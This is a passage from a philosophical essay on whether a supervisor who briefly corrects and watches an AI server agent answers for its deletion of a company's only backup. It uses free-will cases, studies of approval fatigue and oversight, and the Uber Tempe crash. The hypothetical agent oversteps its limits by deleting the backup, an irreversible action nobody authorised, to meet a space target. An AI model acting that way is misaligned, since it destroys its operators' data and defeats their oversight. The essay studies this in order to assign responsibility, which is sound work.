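The third row is the most troubling for Frankfurt. A supervisor who watches the deletion with a finger near the button but has resolved never to press it seems at least as responsible as one who was ready to press it and failed to do so in time. If guidance were the only basis for responsibility, her resolution would make her less responsible. So her responsibility must have another basis.

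### The learner and the instructor

The watcher's presence might also affect how far the action belongs to whoever is carrying it out. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), John Martin Fischer considers a driver who turns right in the ordinary way. Unknown to him, the steering has a fault that would send the car right even if he tried to go elsewhere. He doesn't try, so the fault plays no part. Fischer notes that the example works equally well with a dual-control driving-school car, where the learner steers right while an instructor sits ready to make the car go right if the learner shows any inclination to do otherwise.

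Fischer uses such cases to separate two kinds of control. The learner has guidance control in actually steering the car to the right, but lacks regulative control, which is the power to make the car go somewhere else. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer, 1999), he says the learner has control *of* the car's movement without control *over* it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop the distinction at length in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

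On their view, moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. A person has guidance control of an action if her own decision-making mechanism produces it and is moderately responsive to reasons. Such a mechanism lets her recognise reasons in a coherent pattern and would, in at least some possible situation, lead her to act differently because of one. The instructor's presence changes none of this, so it doesn't reduce the learner's responsibility for the turn.

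Frankfurt and Fischer use "guidance" differently. Frankfurt's driver guides a car even though he never adjusts it, while Fischer's learner has guidance control because he is steering. The learner's instructor is ready and able to intervene, so he has guidance in Frankfurt's sense. In Fischer's terms, he seems to have regulative control of the turn but not guidance control.

Di Nucci points out an odd consequence of Frankfurt's account in a note in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. If readiness to intervene is enough for guidance, then Black takes part in what Jones does even when Black does nothing. The instructor would likewise share in every turn the learner makes. Fischer treats someone who merely stands ready to intervene as a bystander and attributes the turn to the learner.

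Keith Wyma, whom Fischer discusses, describes a similar situation from his childhood. When he first rode a bicycle without training wheels, his father ran alongside with his hands resting lightly on him, ready to tighten his grip but not holding him up. Wyma wondered afterwards whether the ride had been his own. He concludes that it had, because he could have faltered and made his father steady him, but didn't. Fischer rejects the general principle Wyma draws from this. He argues that a merely accidental way of escaping responsibility can't be what makes someone responsible. Fischer's own account would still count the ride as the child's, because the child pedalled and steered.

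Most people would probably agree with that verdict, and the father can still deserve some credit for the child's safety. Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so he can gain some without the child losing any. The verdict is less comfortable when applied to an AI agent, because the learner and the child can answer for what they do. If the supervisor's watching doesn't reduce the agent's role in the deletion, and the agent is exempt from moral responsibility, the deletion is the act of a system that nobody can blame. Fischer's argument therefore doesn't clear the supervisor of blame, but if she is responsible for anything, it is for something other than the deletion itself.

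### Whether two parties can guide one action

The two accounts might both be right if the watcher and the driver were guiding the action together. Mattei examines what this would take, using the example of two climbers whose harnesses are linked. They agree to lean back on the count of three and descend a cliff side by side. At "three" they both faint from anxiety, slump backwards into the correct position, and descend as planned. Their shared intention caused the descent, but nobody controlled it. Mattei concludes that acting together requires a capacity for joint guidance.

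This capacity has two components. Each person must represent the shared task, which Mattei calls task co-representation, and they must have a sense of being committed to it together. It isn't enough for each person to control her own part, because they also have to adjust to each other. They don't need to deliberate first, since Mattei holds that both components can arise automatically, for instance through mere exposure to coordination.

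A driving lesson plausibly meets these conditions. Instructor and learner both know what each is supposed to do, and both are committed to completing the lesson safely. They can then carry out the lesson together while each turn of the wheel remains the learner's action. If so, Frankfurt's account is partly right about the lesson as a whole, and Fischer's verdict holds for the individual turn. Black and Jones, by contrast, share no task or commitment, because Jones doesn't know that Black exists. On Mattei's conditions they aren't acting jointly, no matter how ready Black is to intervene.

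The supervisor and the server agent fall between these cases. The agent's working text contains her request and her correction, which could count as a minimal representation of a shared task. But the agent has a task but no duties, and there is little reason to think it has a sense of commitment to her. Mattei's theory is about human psychology, so applying it to software is speculative, but as it stands it doesn't support the idea that the supervisor and agent guide the run jointly. The supervisor may feel that they are working as a team, but if that feeling can arise automatically from coordination, it is poor evidence that they share control.

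The conditions are more useful when two people watch the same agent. Suppose the supervisor and a colleague agree that she will watch the customer folder and he will watch the backups. They are committed to a shared task, so a judge should assess their watch as a joint effort. She would have a good reason not to check the backups, which she would lack if she were watching alone.

### What the watcher answers for

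If the deletion isn't the supervisor's own action, the natural alternative is that she let it happen. In *On States, Actions, Omissions and Norms* (1997), Risto Hilpinen warns that letting something happen shouldn't be treated as a way of causing it. Otherwise a person would count as the agent of everything she could have prevented by acting differently earlier. He adds that a person can still be responsible for a result she merely failed to prevent, and that letting it happen can be as objectionable as bringing it about.

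Hilpinen also points out that in cases of negligence, people say a harm was "due to" someone who failed to act because they have already decided that she was required to prevent it. The same can happen with the word "control". A manager who says that the supervisor was in control at 14:20 may mean only that she ought to have stopped the agent. If so, the manager can't use the supervisor's control as evidence that she is to blame.

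Fischer's account of omissions avoids this circle. On this account, a person has guidance control of her failure to do something if the failure comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism and the outcome is suitably sensitive to what she does with her body. The supervisor on standing watch normally satisfies both conditions. Nothing is interfering with her judgement, and if she pressed the stop button at 14:19, the backup would survive. Her failure to press it is therefore attributable to her. So is the failure of the supervisor who has resolved never to press it, which supplies the basis for responsibility that Frankfurt's condition left out. If the button is dead, nothing she does affects the outcome, so she isn't responsible for failing to save the backup. She may still be responsible for not trying if she saw the deletion coming and sat still, believing that the button worked.

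Because the supervisor was watching, it is fair to ask her why she let this deletion go ahead. If she had left at 14:00, it would be fair to ask instead why she left. Watching doesn't make the agent's deletion her own act or prove that she is to blame. She may have a good answer, for example that the command on her screen gave only a folder number and nothing identified the folder as the backup.

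An overseer who looks away to avoid answering for what she sees has to answer for looking away. One might object that this penalises the conscientious overseer, who faces a question about the backup that she could have avoided by going to lunch. But she controls whether she leaves or looks away far more directly than she controls the agent, and wanting to avoid the question is a worse answer than most of those available to someone who stayed.

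## Whether a brief correction makes the outcome the overseer's own

The supervisor was watching the agent, and at 13:58 she redirected it to a different folder. A critic could argue that she is therefore responsible for everything it did afterwards, including its deletions. Philosophers have discussed a similar case, in which one person briefly redirects another who then finishes the job, as a side issue in the debate about free will.

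### Black, Jones and Smith

The debate concerns the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. The principle seems to explain many ordinary excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals a colleague's lunch. If a bully coerced him or someone brainwashed him, he had to steal it, and blaming him seems inappropriate.

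Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. In his first examples, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. But suppose he acts on his original decision, although he would have given in to the threat if he had decided differently. Frankfurt held that Jones is then as responsible as he would have been without the threat, because the threat didn't lead him to act.

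In Frankfurt's main example, Jones sees no threat. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which in Di Nucci's later version is killing a man called Smith. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if Jones is about to decide against the killing. In that case, Black would make sure that Jones decided to kill Smith and did so. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, since everything happened just as it would have without Black.

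Di Nucci considers the case where Black does step in. Frankfurt's argument requires Jones to kill Smith in that case too, because otherwise Jones could have avoided killing him. But if Black works Jones's nerves directly, Jones can't adjust or stop his own movements, so he doesn't guide them. Under Frankfurt's later theory, movements that the agent doesn't guide aren't actions. Di Nucci compares Jones to a policeman's baton, which nobody would blame for a blow. If Di Nucci is right, the later theory conflicts with Frankfurt's 1969 example.

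### Grabbing the wheel

A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Black might do much less. Di Nucci imagines Jones driving a car, about to miss the exit that Black wants him to take. Black grabs the wheel just long enough to steer it to the exit, then lets Jones drive the rest of the way. Black has made Jones's driving less free, but Jones is still driving. Similarly, Black might take only a moment to change Jones's decision, then leave him to carry out a complicated killing by himself.

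Di Nucci replies that Black had to intervene because Jones was about to spare Smith, so once Black stops intervening, Jones will presumably return to his own plan and Smith will live. A defender could stipulate that the brief intervention somehow guarantees the killing, but Di Nucci thinks the most obvious way to guarantee it is for Black to take over.

Alternatively, Black could redirect Jones and then keep watch in case Jones turns back. If Jones carries on without further interference, the situation is like the original one, in which Black watched and did nothing, so Jones acts and is responsible. Di Nucci objects that this version also changes Frankfurt's example, which allowed only two courses of events, by adding another for each moment at which Black might have to step in again. And if Jones keeps trying to turn back, Black will have to keep intervening, which Di Nucci considers equivalent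 to a takeover.

These possibilities correspond closely to the patterns in the server case.

| What Black does | Di Nucci's conclusion | Pattern in the server case |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects Jones and lets go | Jones returns to his own plan | Correct and leave |
| Guarantees the killing | Black has taken over and Jones doesn't act | Takeover |
| Redirects Jones and keeps watch | Jones acts and is responsible | Correct and stand watch |
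| Redirects Jones again and again | Black has taken over | Correct again and again |

If the argument applied unchanged to AI agents, the supervisor would own the outcome when she took over or kept correcting the agent, and the action would remain the agent's own when she corrected it once and then watched. Two of these results need qualifying even before we consider how an AI agent differs from Jones.

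One consequence of the guidance account concerns overseers who only watch. Di Nucci notes that, on this account, Black takes part even when idle, which means that Jones isn't the only participant. Di Nucci discusses a similar case elsewhere. Ian fires at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway and steers it into her. Di Nucci judges that the superhero killed Jen and Ian didn't. He suggests that if the shot is accurate and the superhero only stands by, both may have guidance and both may intentionally kill her. He finds this plausible because the superhero could easily have saved Jen. But that fact supports only the weaker claim that the superhero let her die. A supervisor who watches the deletion is likewise better described as letting it happen.

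The other claim is that constant correction amounts to a takeover. This is convincing for Black, who pushes Jones towards the same destination every time. But if the supervisor types "not that folder" at each wrong turn, she only rules out folders, and the agent still selects the next one. However many times she does this, she hasn't chosen the backup. Her corrections would amount to a takeover only if, taken together, they specified what to delete.

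### How correcting an agent differs from steering Jones

According to Di Nucci's argument, an intervention is either a nudge that wears off or a guarantee that amounts to a takeover. Frankfurt's example requires the guarantee because it is meant to show that Jones had no alternative. An overseer only has to make the right result likely, and most corrections probably do only that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a threat or a hypnotic suggestion can have any strength from mild to overwhelming, and that any line marking where it removes a person's alternatives would be arbitrary. The same seems true of any line between nudging an agent and taking over from it.

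A brief intervention can also have a lasting effect. Frankfurt let readers choose Black's method, and suggested a threat, a potion, hypnosis and direct manipulation of the brain, among others. Di Nucci quotes only the last of these, which best suits his argument. A threat takes seconds to make and can keep Jones working toward the killing for days, while he plans it and controls every movement himself. Di Nucci could answer that Jones might still defy the threat, so it doesn't guarantee the killing. This answer would protect his argument against Frankfurt, but it would also confirm that a brief intervention can redirect someone for a long time without a takeover.

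*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) examines an even shorter intervention, in an example by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will therefore decide to murder Ms White. Pereboom holds that Plum acts intentionally but isn't responsible. Buckareff denies that Plum exercises intentional agency at all, because other people determined the result by intervening directly in his brain. On either view, the neuroscientists can't excuse themselves by saying that they only pressed a button once. So the supervisor can't excuse herself by saying that her message was brief, though she didn't guarantee the outcome and wanted nobody harmed.

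The supervisor's message resembles the neuroscientists' button in that it can change what the agent is aiming at. When Black grabs the wheel, he changes where the car is but not where Jones wants to go. A typed correction enters the working text, so the model receives it again at every later step unless compaction removes it. The supervisor's correction lasted, since the server agent never went back to the customer folder, even when it ran short of space. But she had not taken over, because the agent still worked out every command itself.

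The agent did revert in another sense, because when the archives ran out it went on looking for space, which was the task the supervisor had given it at 13:50. Black's influence ends when Jones returns to his original plan, because that plan is his own, but the agent's original task came from the supervisor. Her strongest link to the deletion of the backup is therefore the original request, which a judge who looks only at the correction will miss. If she had asked the agent to free the space "whatever it takes", those words would count against her more than anything she typed at 13:58.

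Black and the supervisor also intervene for different purposes. Black pushes Jones towards a result that Black wants. The first half of the supervisor's message, "not that folder", steers the agent away from an error without choosing among the remaining folders. It would be strange if preventing one harm made her responsible for whatever harm came next. The second half, "use the old archives", does choose a target, so with regard to the archives she is in Black's position, though without his bad motive. A judge should therefore assess the two halves separately.

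Finally, people can blame Jones for killing Smith, but perhaps they can't blame the agent for deleting the backup. When Black redirects Jones and then only watches, it is fairly easy to accept that the killing is Jones's act, because Jones can answer for it. It would be a mistake to assign the deletion to the supervisor just so that someone answers for it, because her message had the same effect on the agent whether or not the agent can be blamed. If it can't be, that may be a reason to look harder at everyone who contributed, including the deployer and the developer, but it isn't evidence that the supervisor contributed more.

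### Results that pass through a second agent

In *Natural Agency* (1989), the philosopher John Bishop asks when something still counts as a person's own action if the causal chain from her intention to her movement passes through someone else's deliberate act. His examples concern a person's control of her own body, so they apply to the server case only by analogy. They are still useful because they compare a helper who merely passes on an intention with one who decides how to carry it out.

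The review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop* describes two of Bishop's cases. In one, an artificial nerve in a patient's body snaps, and a neurophysiologist holds the ends together until someone can solder them. This lets the patient move as she intends, and Bishop judges that her movements are still her own intentional actions. In the other, the normal route from the patient's brain to her body is blocked. A neurophysiologist reads her intentions from a control panel and triggers the movements she intended. Bishop judges that she isn't acting, because the neurophysiologist is in control. In a passage that Buckareff quotes, Bishop adds that even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of matching her intentions, how her body moves is still up to him.

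In both cases, the patient's body would have moved differently if she had intended something different, so Bishop needed another way to distinguish them. He chose feedback, the information people normally receive about how a movement is going and use to adjust it. He proposed that if the process involves feedback, the feedback must return to the person whose intention started the process. The neurophysiologist at the control panel receives it instead of the patient, so the movement isn't hers.

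The server agent is more like the neurophysiologist at the control panel than the one holding the nerve, because it reads the supervisor's message and works out what to do. The agent receives the result of each command in its working text. The supervisor also sees the results while she is watching, but not after 14:00. By analogy, under Bishop's test the deletions before 14:00 would be closer to being her own acts than the later ones.

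That may be right about her control over the deletions, but it doesn't reliably show how responsible she is for them. Suppose the archives contained the company's only signed contracts. The supervisor would be just as responsible for a contract deleted at 14:05 as for one deleted at 13:59, because she ordered the agent to clear the whole folder.

Critics have also found problems with the test by changing the nerve and control panel cases. The review changes the nerve case so that the neurophysiologist must keep adjusting his grip as the patient moves. He then receives feedback, but the patient still seems to be acting. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* changes the control panel case so that the neurophysiologist relays the feedback to the patient. Both then receive it, so the test can no longer explain why one case counts as her action and the other doesn't. The paper also discusses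 Christopher Peacocke's simpler rule, which excludes every chain that runs through another person's intentions. It calls this rule arbitrary because the rule would also exclude the case of the patient whose nerve someone is holding.

The more useful requirement for the server case is that the result depend on what the person intended, though Bishop thought this insufficient by itself. The deletion of the archives meets it, because the supervisor wanted the agent to clear them and told it to, and the agent would have gone to a different folder if she had named one. The deletion of the backup doesn't meet it, because she had no intention about the backup. That deletion would therefore not count as her intentional act even if the agent were completely passive.

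Buckareff extends Bishop's cases to machines. He argues that a device can disrupt someone's agency without being an agent in the philosophical sense, because a device that steps in would carry out its designer's intentions by proxy. "By proxy" describes the clearing of the archives well, since the agent carried out the supervisor's intention, but not the loss of the backup, which neither she nor the developer intended.

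### Whether the agent's choice breaks the causal chain

A supervisor might argue that even if her correction started a chain of events leading to the loss, the agent's choice broke it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a rule of this kind in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Under their rule, if a person freely and deliberately does harm, that act normally breaks the chain between the harm and anything someone else did earlier. For example, if the supervisor lends a colleague her keys and he deliberately sets fire to the server room, the rule counts the fire as his doing, not hers.

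Anglo-American criminal law contains a similar principle called the autonomy doctrine. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that this doctrine should not be a moral rule. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone as a result. Omar is free not to kill Mouzone, but does. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, also with an 80% chance of killing him.

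In both cases, Stringer directly controls only his own decision and bodily movements, speaking in one and pulling a trigger in the other. He intends the death and causes it in the way he foresees. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both. Omar is fully blameworthy too, while the gun is responsible for nothing. The argument is persuasive, at least about blame, because finding a willing killer does not seem to make Stringer any less blameworthy.

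If Blomberg is right, the agent's free choice wouldn't excuse the supervisor for a deletion she intended. But his argument depends on Stringer's intention, and the supervisor didn't intend to lose the backup. On recklessness and negligence, he says only that a person who brings about another's wrongdoing in those ways can plausibly be responsible for it, and less than fully blameworthy. He also mentions philosophers who require a closer relationship between the two parties. David Atenasio requires the first person to have authorised the second to act on her behalf, and Eric Wiland requires them to be acting together, with the second taking direction from the first. The supervisor authorised and directed the clearing of the archives, but it is less clear that she authorised deleting the backup, unless a request for space covers anything that takes up space.

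The agent's choice probably doesn't break the chain of causation under Hart and Honoré's rule. It may have been deliberate in a limited sense, since the agent searched for large files, found the backup and deleted it to reach its target. But it is doubtful that the choice was free, and the agent may have had no information showing that this was the only backup. When a free adult does harm, that person can answer for it, so it matters less who acted earlier. This reason for the rule doesn't apply to an agent that can't answer for anything.

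However, an unbroken chain shows only that she helped to cause the loss, not that the loss is her own. Di Nucci retells an example from Donald Davidson in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The pigs didn't act freely, so they can't have broken the chain as Omar might. Yet Di Nucci denies that the man killed his enemy intentionally, because he had no control over the pigs. The man is to blame for shooting, and the supervisor did nothing comparable. On the other hand, the server agent was much more predictable than the pigs. She had given it a target, and it was foreseeable that it would look for more space if the archives fell short.

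### A test for three kinds of harm

A judge can compare the text of the correction with the harmful command. If the correction never reached the model, or the agent acted against it, the correction can hardly have made the outcome the overseer's own. The versions of the case below change only the message or the contents of the server.

| Version | The correction | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | "Not that folder, use the old archives" | The archives contain the only signed contracts, and the agent deletes them |
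| Left untouched | "Not that folder, use the old archives" | The archives run out, and the agent deletes the backup |
| Caused by the wording | "Not that folder, use the old one", meaning the archives | The backup is in a folder named "old", and the agent deletes it |

When the agent deletes the contracts, the outcome is the supervisor's own, even though she left before the agent finished. She chose the target and the agent carried out her choice, so it is fair to ask for her reasons. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have known or checked what the archives contained. If a colleague had assured her that they held nothing important, she might have a good excuse.

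Frankfurt's discussion of threats suggests an exception. Suppose the agent had removed the customer folder from its plan and chosen the archives before the overseer's message arrived. Her order would have matched what the agent was already going to do, much as the threat matched what Jones had already decided. She would still have to explain why she approved the deletion, but she wouldn't have caused it. Frankfurt admitted that it can be very hard to know which motive a person acted on. With an agent, a plan saved before the message might show whether it had already chosen the archives.

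If the overseer's message just didn't address the backup, her correction doesn't make its loss her own. The correction was still a cause of the loss, but blaming her for that would count her rescue of the customer records against her. If she is responsible for the loss, it must be because of her original request, her decision to leave, or her failure to heed the warning in the agent's first mistake.

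Harm caused by the wording is harder to classify. The supervisor didn't want the agent to open the folder named "old", but she directly controlled what she typed. If a competent recipient would have understood her words as the agent did, her position is close to that of someone who ordered the deletion. Her fault, if any, was in wording the message carelessly rather than in choosing the archives. If the agent had taken "the old one" to mean every file more than a year old, the reading would be so strained that the fault would lie mainly with the agent's design. In an intermediate case, the agent might list two folders that fitted her description and delete one without asking which she meant. Responsibility would then be shared between her vague message and a design that let the agent guess before an irreversible step.

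A judge can tell bad wording from a gap in the message by rewriting the correction to express the same intention more clearly, without adding a new instruction. If the supervisor had typed "use the folder called archives", the agent would have had no reason to open the folder named "old", so her wording caused the harm. In the version where the archives run out, naming them more precisely wouldn't have helped. She would have had to add "and leave the backup alone", a new instruction about something she hadn't considered.

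An investigator with a copy of the server could test this by restarting the agent from 13:58 with each message. A model's output can vary between runs, so a single rerun would prove little. But if the agent deleted the backup in, say, 18 of 20 reruns with the original wording and 1 of 20 with the clearer wording, that would be good evidence that the wording caused the deletion.

Responsibility can depend on what the supervisor had in mind. If by "use the old archives" she meant that the agent should use nothing else, adding "only" would have made her meaning clearer, and the loss of the backup would count as a result of her wording. If she hadn't thought about what would happen when the archives ran out, "only" would have been a new instruction. No log records which was true, and after the loss she has a reason to remember it in her own favor. What she typed to colleagues at the time, or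 in earlier sessions with the agent, would be better evidence than her later account.

The test also assumes she acted in good faith. Suppose she wanted the backup gone, knew that the archives were too small, and expected the agent to turn to the backup next. She could type the same harmless-looking message and leave the room. Going by the text alone, the deletion would fall outside her correction, but on Blomberg's argument she would be fully blameworthy for it because she deliberately arranged the conditions for it. If she knew the archives were too small and simply didn't care what the agent deleted next, she would be reckless and still blameworthy, though less so. Before accepting that a harm lay outside the correction, a judge therefore needs to find out what she knew about the size of the archives when she sent the agent there.

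## Whether the overseer could have prevented the outcome

The remaining grounds for blaming the supervisor all assume she could have prevented the loss of the backup. Under the control condition, a judge has to ask whether she had the time and authority to stop the agent, enough information to see what it was doing, and a working stop button. Under the knowledge condition, the judge asks whether she could have known she needed to press it.

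The answers change over the half hour.

| Moment | Could she have stopped the agent? | Could she have known she should? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50, before the start | Yes, by waiting until she was free to watch | She knew only that agents sometimes make mistakes |
| 13:58, when she corrects it | Yes, the button is in front of her | The agent has just chosen the customer records |
| 14:00, when she leaves | Yes | She knows about the first mistake, and could check whether the archives are large enough |
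| 14:18, when it finds the backup | Only if she has stayed | Only if she sees the search and understands it |

A stop button is weak evidence that the overseer could have prevented the outcome until someone has shown that it works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between a control that is documented, one that someone has observed during an action, and one that changes an outcome. The server agent's manual might describe a stop button, and a colleague might once have seen "stopped" appear on the screen, but neither proves that pressing the button saves the files. An overseer might also have a working button but no authority to use it, for example if only her manager may halt a maintenance job.

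### Whether she would have noticed

If the supervisor had stayed, she would have had three minutes between when the agent emptied the archives and when it deleted the backup. That is ample time to press a button, but it is unclear whether she would have seen any reason to.

Attention to a monotonous display falls off quickly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported tests in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and signalled whenever it made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour.

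People who approve an agent's commands seem to tire in a similar way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent and answered its permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own data at risk, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic check to replace human approval. Careless testers may also have got through more requests, which would explain part of the decline. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to be obviously dangerous.

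The same article reports that ordinary users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The server case fits this pattern fairly well. The supervisor caught the first mistake when the customer folder appeared in the agent's plan, but at 14:20 she would have had to catch a single command among many.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Knowing about the danger may not help much, since developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and have more requests to answer. The respondents were volunteers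 describing their own habits, so the exact percentage matters less than the gap between reviewing an agent's output and reviewing its actions. Reviewing the output would not reveal, for example, that the agent had deleted a backup.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people catch defects in an agent's code when nothing warns them. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and in another two, a defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

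In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did some checking beyond what the task required, but in 23 of those 65 the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of the defect and misread it. Beginners resolved 16.7% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research that long reliance on agents erodes the skills that oversight needs. For example, a supervisor who hasn't cleared a server by hand for two years may no longer recognise a backup from its folder name.

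In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The supervisor too had just seen the agent fail, and then saw it behave correctly during her two minutes of watching. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, her relaxed attention at 14:00 was a common human reaction, though one that a careful person would have to guard against.

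*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports little benefit from a display designed to improve oversight. Twelve people judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly, using either the usual list of the agent's steps or a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong, and the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence when accepting wrong answers was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old one.

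The most encouraging evidence comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of manipulative web pages, such as forms with harmful options already ticked. It compared people who used the pages themselves with people who watched an agent use them and could step in. The watchers avoided 10 of 16 types of manipulation more often than the people working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, but its table doesn't support that figure. The watchers reported noticing fewer manipulations, and did better largely because they ended the task whenever the agent did something unexpected.

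The supervisor therefore didn't have to recognise the backup to save it. She only had to notice that the agent had left the archives, and stop it. Staying would have given her a real chance of preventing the loss, though nobody could reliably say how large. The experiments also suggest that an overseer who watches in good faith and misses one bad command has often done no worse than most people would. But the supervisor gave up her chance by leaving, and she can't defend that on the grounds that others might have stayed and still missed the command.

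### Why a weak feeling of authorship settles little

The supervisor may sincerely say that the deletion didn't feel like her doing. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an outcome the sense of agency, and automation tends to weaken it.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied people supervising a simulated aircraft. They measured intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they are. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the procedure. When an alarm showed a conflict, participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. They then saw whether the manoeuvre had succeeded, and estimated the time between the button press and this feedback. The researchers tested four levels of automation. The estimates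 grew longer as automation increased, which indicates weaker binding. They were also related to participants' direct reports of their control.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, which used a joystick task, cites growing evidence that assistance can strengthen a person's sense of agency when they operate continuously and the assistance improves their performance. It proposes a turning point beyond which more automation weakens that sense. The supervisor was probably well past any such point, since she typed one line and then watched.

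According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, the ability to see oneself as an agent plays a key role in assigning moral and legal responsibility. This is plausible for a general capacity, which someone might lack through illness, but much less plausible for how strongly a person feels like an agent on a particular occasion.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports an experiment in which people who were coerced into an action felt less agency than people who chose it freely, and commanders felt less agency when they coerced others than when they acted themselves. But a commander is no less responsible because someone else carried out the order. An operator who types orders to an agent may also feel less agency, for much the same reason. An overseer may also feel fully in control when the stop button is disconnected.

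The time estimates also measure only how a person perceives a short interval after a keypress, which is much narrower than responsibility. The deletion in the supervisor's case came twenty minutes after she left. The research is more useful to designers, because people who feel detached from what an agent does may watch it less closely. A company that knows this has a reason not to depend on their watching.

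### The time needed to take back control

Someone who notices a problem still needs time to act on it. Driving researchers have studied this extensively by measuring how long drivers take to resume control from an automated system. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, and when the warning made a sound or vibrated. Drivers who were holding a device or looking away from the road took longer, and age had no consistent effect.

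Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, so conditions that slow the average driver also make it harder to predict how slow a particular driver will be. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the analysis used group averages, so some individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions belong among these outliers. The analysis also measured only how fast people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. A judge who asks whether "the average person" had time to react may therefore not learn whether a particular overseer could have prevented the outcome.

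The overseer of a software agent can usually stop it first and work out the problem afterwards, whereas a driver who takes the wheel must steer correctly at once. But stopping is not always safe. For example, an abrupt stop could destroy data if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

### The Tempe crash

The best-known case of failed human oversight is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Just before ten at night, a test car driven by Uber's software struck her as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber relied on a safety driver to watch the road and intervene. The woman doing that job had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

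The car's sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, summarise the sequence of events the investigators established.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then kept changing its classification of her and restarting its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to swerve round her, treating her as a stationary obstacle |
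| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Alerted the safety driver that the car was slowing down |

Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before acting on an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact.

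At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in 0.2 seconds, so nobody could have used that warning. If a driver who was already watching the road took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she would have needed about 50 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in 2.8 seconds. Herzberg was within range of the sensors for twice as long. A person might not have seen her that early at night, but the road was dry and had street lighting.

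Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months before the collision, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, and its testing unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

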